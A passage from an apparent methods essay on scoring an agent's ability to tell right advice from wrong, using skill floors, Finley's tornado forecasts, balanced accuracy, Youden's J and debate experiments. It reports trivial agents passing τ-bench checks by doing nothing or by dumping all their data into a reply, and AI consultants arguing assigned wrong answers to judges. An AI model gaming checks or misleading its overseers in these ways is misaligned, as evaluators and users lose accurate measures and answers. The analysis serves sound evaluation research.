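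A negative score means that a constant rule would have done better, but it doesn't show whether the agent can tell good advice from bad. The discriminator has the same ability at all four levels, yet it scores below zero at two of them because it rejects too much of a good advisor's advice and follows too much of a bad one's. The never-trust agent has no such ability, and its skill with the 0.9 advisor is −2.86 because it makes 270 errors where always trusting makes 70.

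The endoscopists are in this position. Siding with the program in all 310 disagreements would have produced 70 errors, but they made 174, giving them a skill score of −1.49.

The formula needs one change to cover all steps, because no one can score 1 when both parties are wrong on some of them. With the 0.3 advisor, a flawless judge of advice scores 0.79, against a floor of 0.70. Dividing by 1 − floor would give that judge a skill of only 0.30. Wheatcroft raises the same objection about weather forecasts, where noisy observations make a perfect score unattainable. Here we know the attainable maximum, so we can replace 1 with 0.79. The discriminator's skill over all steps is then −0.055/0.09, or −0.61, the same as on disagreement steps. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* likewise uses a rational decision-maker to set both a baseline and an upper benchmark.

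### A separate floor for each advisor

Suppose an experimenter pools all 1,840 disagreements in the running example and computes a single floor. The advisors are right in 720 of them, so the best constant policy is never to trust, which gets 1,120 right. The prior-matcher gets 1,320 right. Its skill against the pooled floor is 200/720, or 0.28, because it knows which advisors are reliable. Against a separate floor at each level, its skill is always 0, because it never discriminates between right and wrong advice from the same advisor.

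Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show the same effect with an imaginary planet that has two islands, one warm and one cold. Each day's temperature and its forecast are independent random draws from that island's climate. On either island alone, forecasts of whether the temperature will be above zero have no skill. When the islands are pooled, three standard scores show positive skill, which grows as the difference between the two climates increases. The pooled calculation uses the same probability of a day above zero for both islands, so forecasts are rewarded for reflecting that one island is warmer.

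The effect is large in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain across the contiguous United States. They got a score of about 0.415 when they pooled every location, but only about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often it rains that much, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

They suggest scoring each group separately or choosing events that are equally common in every group. The second option is awkward in a test of trust, because making right and wrong advice equally common with every advisor would remove the differences in reliability that the agent is supposed to notice. They also advise checking, before scoring anyone, that a forecast with no skill really gets zero. In a test with several advisors, the prior-matcher can be used for this check, since it will score above zero if the floor has been mistakenly pooled across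 advisors.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists have known about the no-skill floor since 1884. That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts the pooled results in one table:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
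|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that came true. Over the whole period this was 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

A tornado corresponds to a piece of wrong advice and a tornado forecast to a rejection, so forecasting "no tornado" every time is the always-trust policy. That policy makes 51 errors and Finley made 95, so his skill against the floor is −44/51, or −0.86. His forecasts were clearly informative, though, since a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. Like the discriminator with the 0.9 advisor, he fell below the floor because fewer than half of his calls against the usual outcome were correct.

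A month after Finley published, *Science* printed an objection signed "G", who wrote that "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" (quoted in Beh, 2024, *Looking Into the i of the Storm*). G argued that such a person would average fully 95%, so the value of an expert's work is whatever the expert achieves beyond that. Beh suspects that "G" was the geologist G. K. Gilbert but has found no confirmation.

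Gilbert wrote the first full reply, in September 1884. He pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have been 98.2% accurate, and traced the fallacy to treating forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally difficult. His own measure leaves out the 2,680 cases in which Finley forecast no tornado and none occurred. It uses the other 123 cases and subtracts the successes expected by chance. If Finley had placed his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have been correct, whereas 28 were, so his score is (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8), or 0.22. Forecasters still use this measure, now called the equitable threat score, and Hamill and Juras recalculated it for rain.

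The philosopher C. S. Peirce followed in November. He imagined that an infallible witness had made some of the forecasts and an ignorant one had guessed the rest, and asked what share the infallible witness must have made to produce Finley's table. The answer is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the share of quiet cases in which he forecast one: 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. (Medical researchers know the same quantity as Youden's J.)

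### Random forecasts as the reference

In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle applied Gilbert's correction for luck to Finley's measure, the percentage correct. Meteorologists call the result the Heidke score, after a researcher who proposed it again in 1926. It uses the same formula as skill against the floor, but its reference is a set of random forecasts made with the same frequencies as the real forecasts.

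For Finley, the reference is a forecaster who also predicts 100 tornadoes but scatters them blindly over the 2,803 occasions. We would expect this forecaster to get 1.8 tornadoes and 2,653.8 quiet cases right, a total of 2,655.6. Finley got 2,708 right, so

Heidke score = (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.36

The same forecasts are therefore 36% of the way from random to perfect, and 86% worse than saying "no tornado" every time. The figures differ because random forecasts are much easier to beat. Predicting a tornado 100 times at random produces about 147 errors, while never predicting one produces 51. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for forecasters, suggests that this may partly explain the score's popularity. According to METplus' *Binary Categorical Skill Scores*, a guide to forecast-checking software, users can replace chance with another reference, such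 as the usual climate or a forecast that the weather will stay as it is, so a skill score is hard to interpret unless its reference is named.

In a test of trust, the reference is an agent that follows as much advice as the real one but chooses which advice to follow at random. If the agent follows a share f of the advice it disagrees with, the reference scores qf + (1 − q)(1 − f). The discriminator follows the 0.9 advisor in 220 of their 340 disagreements, so f is 0.65 and the reference scores 0.59. This gives the discriminator a Heidke score of 0.40, compared with a skill of −0.21 against the floor. At the other three levels, its Heidke scores are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.34. The never-trust agent and the prior-matcher score 0 at every level, because an agent that always makes the same choice does exactly as well as its reference.

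This is closer to what we want from a measure of discrimination, because the score is positive at every level for the only agent that can tell good advice from bad. But it still varies with the base rate, from 0.34 to 0.50, even though h and s stay fixed. Doolittle himself thought that averaging success rates over unlike kinds of forecast couldn't produce a useful number, and that removing chance from the average only made its worthlessness harder to see. That seems too harsh to me when every agent faces the same advisor, but he was right that the correction doesn't make scores comparable across different base rates.

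The endoscopists score very differently against the two references. They sided with the program in 106 of 310 disagreements. If they had chosen those 106 at random, they would have been right about 128 times. They were right 136 times, for a Heidke score of 0.04. So the −1.49 comes mostly from how seldom they followed the program. Their choice of when to follow it was at most slightly better than random.

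### Finding the floor by experiment

The formulas for the floor assume two possible answers. In the earlier example with four options, the 0.3 advisor is right in 90 of 720 disagreements, so 1 − q would put the floor at 0.875, but never trusting scores only 0.68. An experimenter can run the constant policies on the same items and take the higher score instead of deriving a new formula for each test. This takes almost no extra work if the agent's answers before advice are on record. Scoring those answers on every step gives the never-trust score, and scoring the advisor's answers gives the always-trust score.

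Benchmarks for AI agents show why this baseline is worth computing. τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customers' requests while obeying a company's rules, and it scores the agent mainly by whether the company's database ends up in the right state. When the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should not change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that passed 40% of the airline tasks would therefore have a skill of 0.03. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar check, in which an empty record of actions satisfied 5 of the 115 retail test tasks. Other trivial policies may score higher than doing nothing. Some τ-bench tasks require only a short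 text such as "4" in the reply, which an agent could supply by sending the customer all the data it has, so it makes sense to try several trivial policies and use the best as the baseline.

When there are few disagreements, choosing the better of two constant policies after seeing the results sets the floor too high. Suppose an agent disagrees with the 0.7 advisor 20 times. The agent and the advisor should each be right in half of these cases, but one will usually be right more often by luck, and the larger share averages 0.59 rather than 0.50. In 1889 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton raised a related objection to Gilbert's measure, which used the frequency of tornadoes in the period being evaluated, although a forecaster would have had only past records. Murphy agrees that this understates skill. An experimenter who sets the advisors' reliability can avoid the problem by choosing the constant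 policy from the design of the test, before looking at the results.

Shuffling provides the other reference, the random agent with the same follow rate. It randomly reassigns the agent's trust decisions among the steps where the agent and one advisor disagreed, then rescores them. This keeps the follow rate the same but removes any link between following and the quality of the advice. The average score over many shuffles is the reference in the Heidke score, and the spread of the scores shows how easily luck could produce the agent's actual result. For the endoscopists, roughly one shuffle in six would give 136 or more right answers, so these data are weak evidence that they could tell when the program was wrong. Even that estimate treats the 310 decisions as independent, although they come from 22 doctors viewing the same 96 videos. A careful analysis would shuffle each doctor's decisions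 separately.

The shuffling must also stay within a reliability level. If the prior-matcher follows the 0.7 advisor and we shuffle its decisions across all four advisors, its accuracy falls from 0.72 to about 0.52, so it appears to have considerable insight. If we shuffle within each level, its score doesn't change.

Shuffles can test other claims about what an agent has learned. Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan (2026), in *FACTS-MAS*, combined forecasts from several specialised agents to predict the number of homes for sale in 15 US metropolitan areas. The system seemed to benefit from weighting the agents differently when interest rates were rising, falling or stable. The researchers shuffled the interest-rate labels in blocks, which keeps neighbouring weeks together. At the 8-week horizon, 46% of 200 shuffles did at least as well as the true labels, so they concluded that there was no evidence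 the labels helped. Shuffling in blocks also suits trust decisions that come in streaks, as when an agent stops listening for a while after bad advice.

### Unstable ratios and clipped scores

The skill score divides by 1 − floor, which is tiny when one constant policy is nearly always right. If we add an advisor with a reliability of 0.99 to the running example, the agent disagrees with 297 pieces of right advice and 7 of wrong advice in 1,000 steps. Always trusting makes 7 errors and the discriminator makes 76, so the discriminator's skill is −69/7, or about −9.9. Including this fifth level lowers its average skill from −0.04 to −2.0. Each extra error with this advisor lowers the discriminator's skill at that level by 0.14. If a short test contains no wrong advice among the disagreements, the score is undefined.

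Karthikeyan and colleagues first used raw error to decide how much weight each forecasting agent should get. An agent fed with national economic data sometimes got as much weight as better ones, although it had no useful signal. It stayed close to the naive forecast that next month's figure will equal the latest one, which is hard to beat over short periods. Measuring each agent's skill relative to the naive forecast brought this agent down to about zero. But the skill ratio became extreme whenever the naive forecast was almost exactly right. One agent had a median skill of +0.227 but a mean of −0.407, with isolated ratios near −32, so the researchers switched to the median.

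A median works well with hundreds of forecasts but less well with four or five advisors. With so few, adding up the errors before dividing gives a steadier score, while still choosing the best constant policy separately for each advisor. Over the original four levels, the constant policies make 520 errors and the discriminator makes 460, which gives a skill of 0.12. Including the 0.99 advisor changes this to −0.02 instead of −2.0, and the prior-matcher still gets exactly 0. The drawback, which Hamill and Juras also describe for pooled scores, is that the least predictable cases count most. The 0.7 advisor alone supplies 210 of the 520 errors.

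Wheatcroft would report the plain difference in accuracy instead of the ratio, partly because a ratio of two noisy quantities is biased in small samples. He gives the example of two equally good forecasters with normally distributed errors. If they are scored by squared error on N forecasts, the expected skill of one over the other should be zero, but it is −2/(N − 2), or −0.25 for ten forecasts. The plain difference does not have this bias. For the discriminator, the difference is −0.04, 0.25, 0.05 and −0.09 at the four original levels and −0.23 with the 0.99 advisor. Readers also need the floor to interpret the difference, because a gain of 0.05 is a sixth of what was possible with the 0.5 advisor and more than was possible with the 0.99 advisor.

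Some people deal with large negative values by setting every negative score to zero. Karthikeyan and colleagues did something similar in an early version of their system, which gave every agent with negative skill the same small minimum weight. An agent with a skill of −0.01, practically as good as the naive forecast, got the same weight as one at −0.50. The team replaced this rule with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to an exponential of the agent's skill and so preserves the agents' ranking. At the setting they used for housing, the agent at −0.01 gets about 18,000 times the weight of the one at −0.50.

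Clipping also inflates averages. The discriminator's four scores become 0, 0.50, 0.17 and 0, so its average rises from −0.04 to 0.17 and overtakes the prior-matcher's, which is 0 with or without clipping. The gain comes entirely from raising to zero the scores for the two advisors with whom the discriminator's judgement did harm. Clipping would also give an agent that guessed an average above zero, because its unlucky runs would no longer offset its lucky ones.

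## Scores that give right and wrong advice equal weight

Accuracy depends on both how well an agent judges advice and how often the advice is right, so its no-skill floor has to be recalculated for every advisor. The average of the follow rate on right advice (h) and the rejection rate on wrong advice (s) has the same floor for every advisor. With the 0.9 advisor, this average gives the 70 pieces of wrong advice as much total weight as the 270 pieces of right advice.

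### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

This equal-weight composite is usually known as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (h + s) / 2

Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

J = h + s − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

J also equals h − (1 − s), the follow rate on right advice minus the follow rate on wrong advice, so it directly measures discrimination. Peirce applied the same formula to Finley's tornado forecasts.

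A blind policy follows the same share t of right and wrong advice, so h = t and s = 1 − t. Since h + s = 1, balanced accuracy is 0.5 and J is 0 for every t. These values don't depend on the advisor's reliability or the agent's own accuracy.

In the running example, the four agents get these scores at all four reliability levels:

| Agent | h | s | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-trust | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
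| Never-trust | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Prior-matcher | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Discriminator | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Only the discriminator scores above 0.5, and its score no longer depends on which advisor it meets.

As with the no-skill floor, this works only if we treat each advisor separately. If the prior-matcher rejects the 0.7 advisor's advice, it follows 270 of 720 pieces of right advice and rejects 1,050 of 1,120 pieces of wrong advice over all four advisors. Pooling these counts gives a balanced accuracy of 0.66, while averaging the four separate scores gives 0.5.

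*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) gives an example that makes values of J between 0 and 1 easier to interpret. Three students copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the correct answers on a yes/no exam and guess the rest. Their J scores average 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the students guess "yes". We would therefore expect the discriminator's J of 0.50 from an agent that knows for certain whether the advice is right in half of its disagreements and tosses a coin in the rest.

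The endoscopists' h of 0.36 and s of 0.71 give a balanced accuracy of 0.54 and a J of 0.07. Doctors would do about as well if they knew who was right in 7% of the disagreements and followed the program at random in 31% of the others. Rarely following a good program lowers the endoscopists' skill against the floor, but not their J.

### Other ways to combine the two rates

Reporting h and s as a pair gives more information than any average of them. But Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that a pair doesn't give a ranking when two candidates are each better on a different rate. Researchers have combined the rates in several ways, some of which bring back the problem that equal weighting was meant to solve. The table compares the ordinary average with two alternatives and adds two agents with less insight than the discriminator.

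| Agent | h | s | Average (h + s)/2 | Harmonic mean 2hs/(h + s) | Ratio h/(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-trust | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Never-trust | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
| Discriminator | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Trusting agent | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| Stubborn agent | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 4 |

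The harmonic mean is low whenever either rate is low. *ProcessBench* (2024), an early test of whether language models can find mistakes in mathematical reasoning, used it to combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. It made sense to measure the two separately because, among solutions that reached the right final answer, the share with a mistake in the reasoning ranged from 3.5% in one set of problems to 51.8% in another.

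Under the harmonic mean, blind policies no longer tie. One that follows a share t of the advice scores 2t(1 − t), so always trusting scores 0 and flipping a coin scores 0.5, the maximum for a blind policy. The 0 seems fair, since an always-trusting agent never catches an error, but the coin-flipper has no more insight. The coin-flipper even outscores the trusting agent in the table, which has some ability to tell right advice from wrong, following 95% of right advice and only 70% of wrong advice. It would also outscore the endoscopists, whose harmonic mean is 0.48. The harmonic mean suits a designer who can't accept an agent that is weak at either following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, but it mixes discrimination with trust bias.

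The ratio divides the rate at which an agent follows right advice by the rate at which it follows wrong advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, call it the appropriate reliance ratio, though their version of s also counts steps on which both the person and the model were wrong. They had 400 people answer logic questions from the US law school entrance exam and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from a language model. Every blind policy that follows any advice has a ratio of 1, which is a sound baseline, but the ratio can be misleadingly high when both follow rates are small. The stubborn agent in the table follows 4% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice, so its ratio of 4 ranks it above the discriminator even though it rejects nearly all the right advice it gets.

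Bo and colleagues' data show a milder version of this. In the bean task, people could move part of the way towards the advice, so the researchers had to decide how large a move counted as reliance. When they counted any move of more than half of the way, people who saw the advice without any added warning had an h of 0.80 and an s of 0.39. The ratio was 1.32, and J works out to 0.19. When they counted only almost complete adoption of the advice, the same answers from the same people gave an h of 0.47 and an s of 0.68. The ratio rose to 1.45, while J fell to 0.15. The two measures agree better in the logic task, where adding a disclaimer that told people to verify the model's answer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 and J from 0.10 to 0.27.

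Another approach is to score only the cases where the usual choice is wrong. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow rules about things like tool use and output format. An agent may comply with a rule simply because it would have done the same thing anyway, so the researchers removed the rule and reran tasks on nine models to see what they did by default. They labeled a rule from these runs when at least five of the nine models agreed, and relied on existing annotations for many of the other rules. "Against-prior accuracy" counts only the rules that oppose what models do by default.

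All 12 models in the main test scored lower on this measure than on ordinary accuracy, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points and by 5.8 on average. Ordinary accuracy includes the against-prior rules, which supplied 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts, so the 5.8-point gap understates the difference between these rules and all the others, which averaged about 12 points. The scores themselves are less certain than the gaps, because a language model helped grade 87% of the verdicts and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample.

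In a test of trust, the same method would reward an agent that always goes against the default. With the 0.9 advisor, the default is to follow, so only the 70 pieces of wrong advice count, and the score is just s. Never-trust gets 100% and the discriminator 75%. With the 0.3 advisor, the score is h, and always-trust gets 100%. This is less of a problem for Huang and colleagues because a rule usually requires a specific action, which an agent is unlikely to take just by departing from its habits. A test of trust has only two options, so an agent that departs from the default is right in every case that counts.

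Sometimes two groups are too few. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied communities of language-model agents that exchanged messages about a yes/no question over eight rounds, and fitted a model to predict each agent's opinion in the next round. A rule that copies the current opinion gets high accuracy because agents rarely change their minds, and always predicting the more common opinion also does well. The paper therefore sorted the cases into four groups, by whether the agent changed its mind and which opinion it ended up with, and took the unweighted average of the four groups' accuracies.

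Any rule that uses only an agent's current opinion, including both shortcuts, scores 50% on this measure. Suppose the rule predicts "yes" with probability u if the current opinion is "yes" and with probability v if it is "no". Its accuracies on the four groups are u, v, 1 − u and 1 − v, which always average 0.5. In El and colleagues' one-round predictions, copying the current opinion scored exactly 50%, while their best model scored between 75% and 86%. A score of 50% isn't guaranteed for longer forecasts made from the first round alone, where the rule that nobody ever changes their mind scored between 53% and 65% in their main comparison.

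Tests of trust can need four groups for a similar reason. Suppose "yes" is the right answer on 80% of the disagreement steps, for right and wrong advice alike, and an agent ignores the advisor and always says "yes". The advisor says "yes" in 80% of the cases where it is right and "no" in 80% of the cases where it is wrong, so the agent appears to follow 80% of the right advice (h = 0.8) and reject 80% of the wrong advice (s = 0.8). Its balanced accuracy is 0.8, higher than the discriminator's. Splitting each kind of advice by whether the advisor said "yes" or "no" gives an accuracy of 1 in two groups and 0 in the other two, which averages 0.5. A test in which "yes" and "no" are equally often right avoids the problem without the extra groups.

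### Familiar scores that still depend on the base rate

F1 and the Matthews correlation are common alternatives to accuracy when one kind of case is rare. Huynh used F1 to score challenges in Coup, and here it combines h with the share of followed advice that was right. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, here whether the advice was right and whether the agent followed it. Both scores change with the advisor's reliability even when h and s stay fixed.

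| Reliability (r) | F1, always-trust | F1, discriminator | Matthews correlation, discriminator | J, discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.885 | 0.827 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.643 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.269 | 0.482 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

With the 0.9 advisor, always-trust beats the discriminator on F1. That ranking reverses if we treat rejecting wrong advice as the positive outcome, as Huynh did. The discriminator then gets 0.553 and always-trust gets 0. F1 also ignores true negatives, so the version in the table gives no credit for rejecting wrong advice.

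Macro-F1, the average of the two versions of F1, doesn't depend on that choice, but it still depends on the base rate. Its value for the discriminator is 0.69 with the 0.9 advisor and 0.75 with the 0.7 advisor. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, is mathematically the same as the Heidke score and so has the same weakness.

Chicco and colleagues argue that the Matthews correlation is usually the best single number. It is high only if four rates are all high: h, s, the share of followed advice that was right, and the share of rejected advice that was wrong. Balanced accuracy can be high even when one of the last two is very low. In one of their examples, translated into trust decisions, an agent disagrees with 100,000 pieces of right advice and 10 pieces of wrong advice. It follows 90,000 of the right pieces and rejects 9 of the wrong ones, so h, s and balanced accuracy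 are all 0.9. But only 9 of its 10,009 rejections were correct, and its Matthews correlation is 0.03.

If each rejection sends a case to a human expert, the expert will find about one real error in every thousand cases they review. But the same agent might be very useful with a worse advisor, because the large number of mistaken rejections comes from the base rate.

A formula in Chicco and colleagues' paper separates the two influences. If f is the share of the disagreements in which the agent follows the advisor,

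Matthews correlation = J × √[q(1 − q) / (f(1 − f))]

The square root is larger when the agent's decisions are as lopsided as the advice. An agent with an h of 0.95 and an s of 0.50 leans towards following advice, and its J of 0.45 is slightly lower than the discriminator's. With the 0.9 advisor, whose advice is mostly right, this leaning fits and the agent's Matthews correlation is 0.52, well above the discriminator's 0.42. With the 0.3 advisor, whose advice is mostly wrong, its correlation is 0.33, below the discriminator's 0.39.

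Chicco and colleagues recommend J in three exceptional cases: when the test's base rate doesn't represent the real one, when comparing results from different datasets, and when measuring how far performance is from random guessing. Tests of trust usually meet all three conditions. The experimenter often sets the advisor's reliability, agents with different accuracies have different values of q even with the same advisor, and the main question is whether the agent does better than a blind policy. The paper therefore supports using J here, despite its title.

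Collot and colleagues argue for J in a related problem, choosing a language model to grade the outputs of other models. Developers use such judges to estimate how often each model does something, such as breaking a safety policy. The measured difference between two models' violation rates equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's J, so a judge with a J of 0.5 would measure half the true difference.

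In one of their examples, 8.3% of the responses are violations. Judge A catches 76% of them and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each time checking which judge ranked five models most accurately. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

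The simulation didn't include the Matthews correlation, but another example from Collot and colleagues suggests that it might have done well. Violations make up 20% of the responses. Judge A catches 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless responses, while judge B catches 20% and never flags a harmless one. The researchers prefer A, whose J is 0.225 against 0.20. But A flags 7% of all responses and B only 4%, so A's count varies more by chance. Dividing each J by the standard deviation of a single flag gives 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B, so B would separate two similar models more reliably. The Matthews correlation is also higher for B, at 0.41 against 0.35. J measures how much of a real difference between models shows up in the judge's counts, but ranking models from a limited sample also depends on the noise in those counts.

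### The statistical cost of equal weights

Balanced accuracy gives half of the weight to the rarer kind of advice, so its precision depends mainly on how many such cases the test contains. If there are n₁ disagreements with right advice and n₂ with wrong advice, and the steps are independent,

standard error of balanced accuracy = ½ √[h(1 − h)/n₁ + s(1 − s)/n₂]

With the 0.9 advisor, the discriminator's h is estimated from 270 cases, with a standard error of 0.026, and its s from 70 cases, with a standard error of 0.052. The composite has a standard error of 0.029, compared with 0.023 for plain accuracy on the same 340 disagreements. Even with unlimited cases of right advice, the composite's standard error would only fall to 0.026. We would need nearly 3,000 steps per agent to separate the discriminator by two standard errors from an agent with an h and s of 0.70.

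The problem is worse with better advisors. The 0.99 advisor gives wrong advice in only 7 of the disagreements, which raises the standard error of balanced accuracy to 0.083. The formula is also unreliable with so few cases. If the agent rejects all 7, the estimate of s is 1 and its estimated standard error is 0, as if we were certain that the agent never follows wrong advice.

*The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (2010) introduced a Bayesian alternative, and Brodersen, Mathys and colleagues (2012) set out the details in *Bayesian Mixed-Effects Inference on Classification Performance in Hierarchical Data Sets*. Before seeing any data, we treat all values of h and s between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k correct decisions out of n, our uncertainty about a rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Repeatedly drawing h and s at random from their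 distributions and averaging each pair shows how plausible each value of balanced accuracy is. For the agent that rejected 7 out of 7, the 95% interval for s runs from 0.63 to just under 1. If none of the advice was wrong, all values of s remain equally likely, and balanced accuracy has a wide interval instead of being undefined.

For the endoscopists, h has a Beta(87, 155) distribution and s has a Beta(51, 21) distribution. Balanced accuracy then has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.59. The probability that it is below 0.5 is about one in seven, so the evidence of discrimination is weak, as it was in the earlier shuffling test.

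This calculation treats 22 doctors as one person. Brodersen and colleagues warn that pooling everyone's trials assumes people don't differ, so the interval is too narrow, and a person with many trials can dominate the result. Averaging one score per person gives someone with few trials as much weight as someone with many. A related poster by Brodersen, Chumbley and colleagues, *Mixed-effects inference on classification performance in group studies*, includes one subject with 600 trials and 51% accuracy and another with 6 trials and 100% accuracy. Pooling their trials gives 51.5%, while averaging their scores gives 75.5%.

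Their solution is a two-level model in which each person's rates are drawn from a distribution for the whole population. People with few trials get estimates closer to the group's average. One version of the model also allows h and s to be correlated across people. If some people are better judges than others, both rates will be high together, whereas if people differ mainly in how willing they are to follow advice, those with a high h will tend to have a low s.

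For tests with many short episodes, it is simpler to resample the episodes. Suppose the 1,000 steps with the 0.9 advisor come from 50 episodes of 20 steps each. We draw 50 episodes at random with replacement, add up the four outcomes across them, calculate balanced accuracy, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. Like shuffling in blocks, drawing whole episodes preserves streaks. If an agent made the same choice throughout each episode, its 340 disagreements would contain only about 50 independent decisions. We add up the outcomes before calculating h and s because many episodes are too short to have an s of their own.

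The top two models in Huang and colleagues' results were 2.8 points apart in accuracy, with around 3,100 verdicts each. If the verdicts were independent, that gap would be about three standard errors. But they came from only 60 coding tasks, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish any two neighbouring models in the ranking. Accuracy still dropped for all 12 models on rules that go against the default. In a separate experiment on conflicting instructions, the researchers resampled the models and the pairs of instructions at the same time. The endoscopy trial needs similar resampling of both doctors and videos.

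### Making the advice wrong half the time

Experimenters can avoid the loss of precision by making right and wrong advice equally common. Splitting 340 disagreements into 170 of each would lower the standard error of the discriminator's balanced accuracy to 0.023. Plain accuracy on those disagreements would also equal balanced accuracy, and every blind policy would score 0.5 on both.

This design is standard in research on scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker models can check the work of stronger AI systems. In consultancy, a consultant argues for one of two answers and a judge decides which is right. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used this even split to make a fair comparison with debate, where one side always argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one.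 People judging claims about COVID-19 were right 60.0% of the time after consultancy and 70.1% after debate. A judge who always believed the consultant would have scored about 50%.

When a coin toss decides whether a consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, the two cases are balanced only on average. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), some judges happened to get more honest consultants than others. The researchers therefore calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two figures. This average is called balanced accuracy.

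Also, if the agent has its own answer, an advisor that is wrong half the time may not be wrong in half of their disagreements. In the running example, the agent is usually right, so the 0.5 advisor is wrong in 70% of their disagreements. By contrast, Bo and colleagues' participants answered only 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own, while half of the advice was right. After seeing the advice, they were right 46% of the time, but they would have been right 50% of the time if they had always followed it.

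An experimenter can balance right and wrong advice among the disagreements by recording the agent's answers first, picking equal numbers of questions it got right and wrong, and presenting the opposite answer as advice on each. The experiment would also need some questions where the advisor agrees, or the agent could learn that the advisor always contradicts it. However, agents of different ability would be tested on different questions.

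The larger concern is whether people and models treat advice in a balanced test as they would in real use, where advisors are often right far more than half of the time and the people using them know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, accept that assigning answers gives a study equal power to detect effects on right and wrong advice, but point out that it can't test whether people stop checking an AI because they know it is usually right. In their main experiment, 106 people answered difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban with the help of GPT-4's answers. The researchers told them that most of the answers were correct, and 75% were. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, about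 what they would have got by always agreeing with the model.

Errors that an experimenter assigns may also be easier to spot than errors an advisor makes on its own. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The paper suggests that the AI of the time was bad at defending assigned answers and that judges noticed. Human consultants were better at it and fooled judges 40% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer.

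*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared consultancy in which the consultant is assigned an answer to argue for with "open consultancy", in which it chooses the answer. Judges did about equally well in both versions when the consultant was right. When it was wrong, they did worse if it had chosen the answer itself. An s measured with assigned wrong answers may therefore be too high for real use, and weighting right and wrong advice differently can't correct for that.

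*Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. If agreement had risen equally for right and wrong advice, accuracy in a balanced test would have stayed the same. Because accuracy declined, s must have fallen by more than h rose.

Consultancy with assigned answers is still in use. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions for AI judges describe a "consultancy game" and name the statement the consultant is arguing for. A judge who knows it is playing a game has some reason to be on guard, unlike a user asking an ordinary question.

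An experimenter who wants realistic behaviour can keep the advisor's usual reliability, run a longer test, and use balanced accuracy to weight the results afterwards. With the 0.9 advisor, collecting 170 disagreements with wrong advice would take about 2,400 steps. The equal weights are still a choice, and an agent that sensibly follows a very reliable advisor every time will score no better than one that flips a coin. Publishing h and s alongside the composite lets readers reweight them for any other advisor, provided the two rates stay the same with that advisor.

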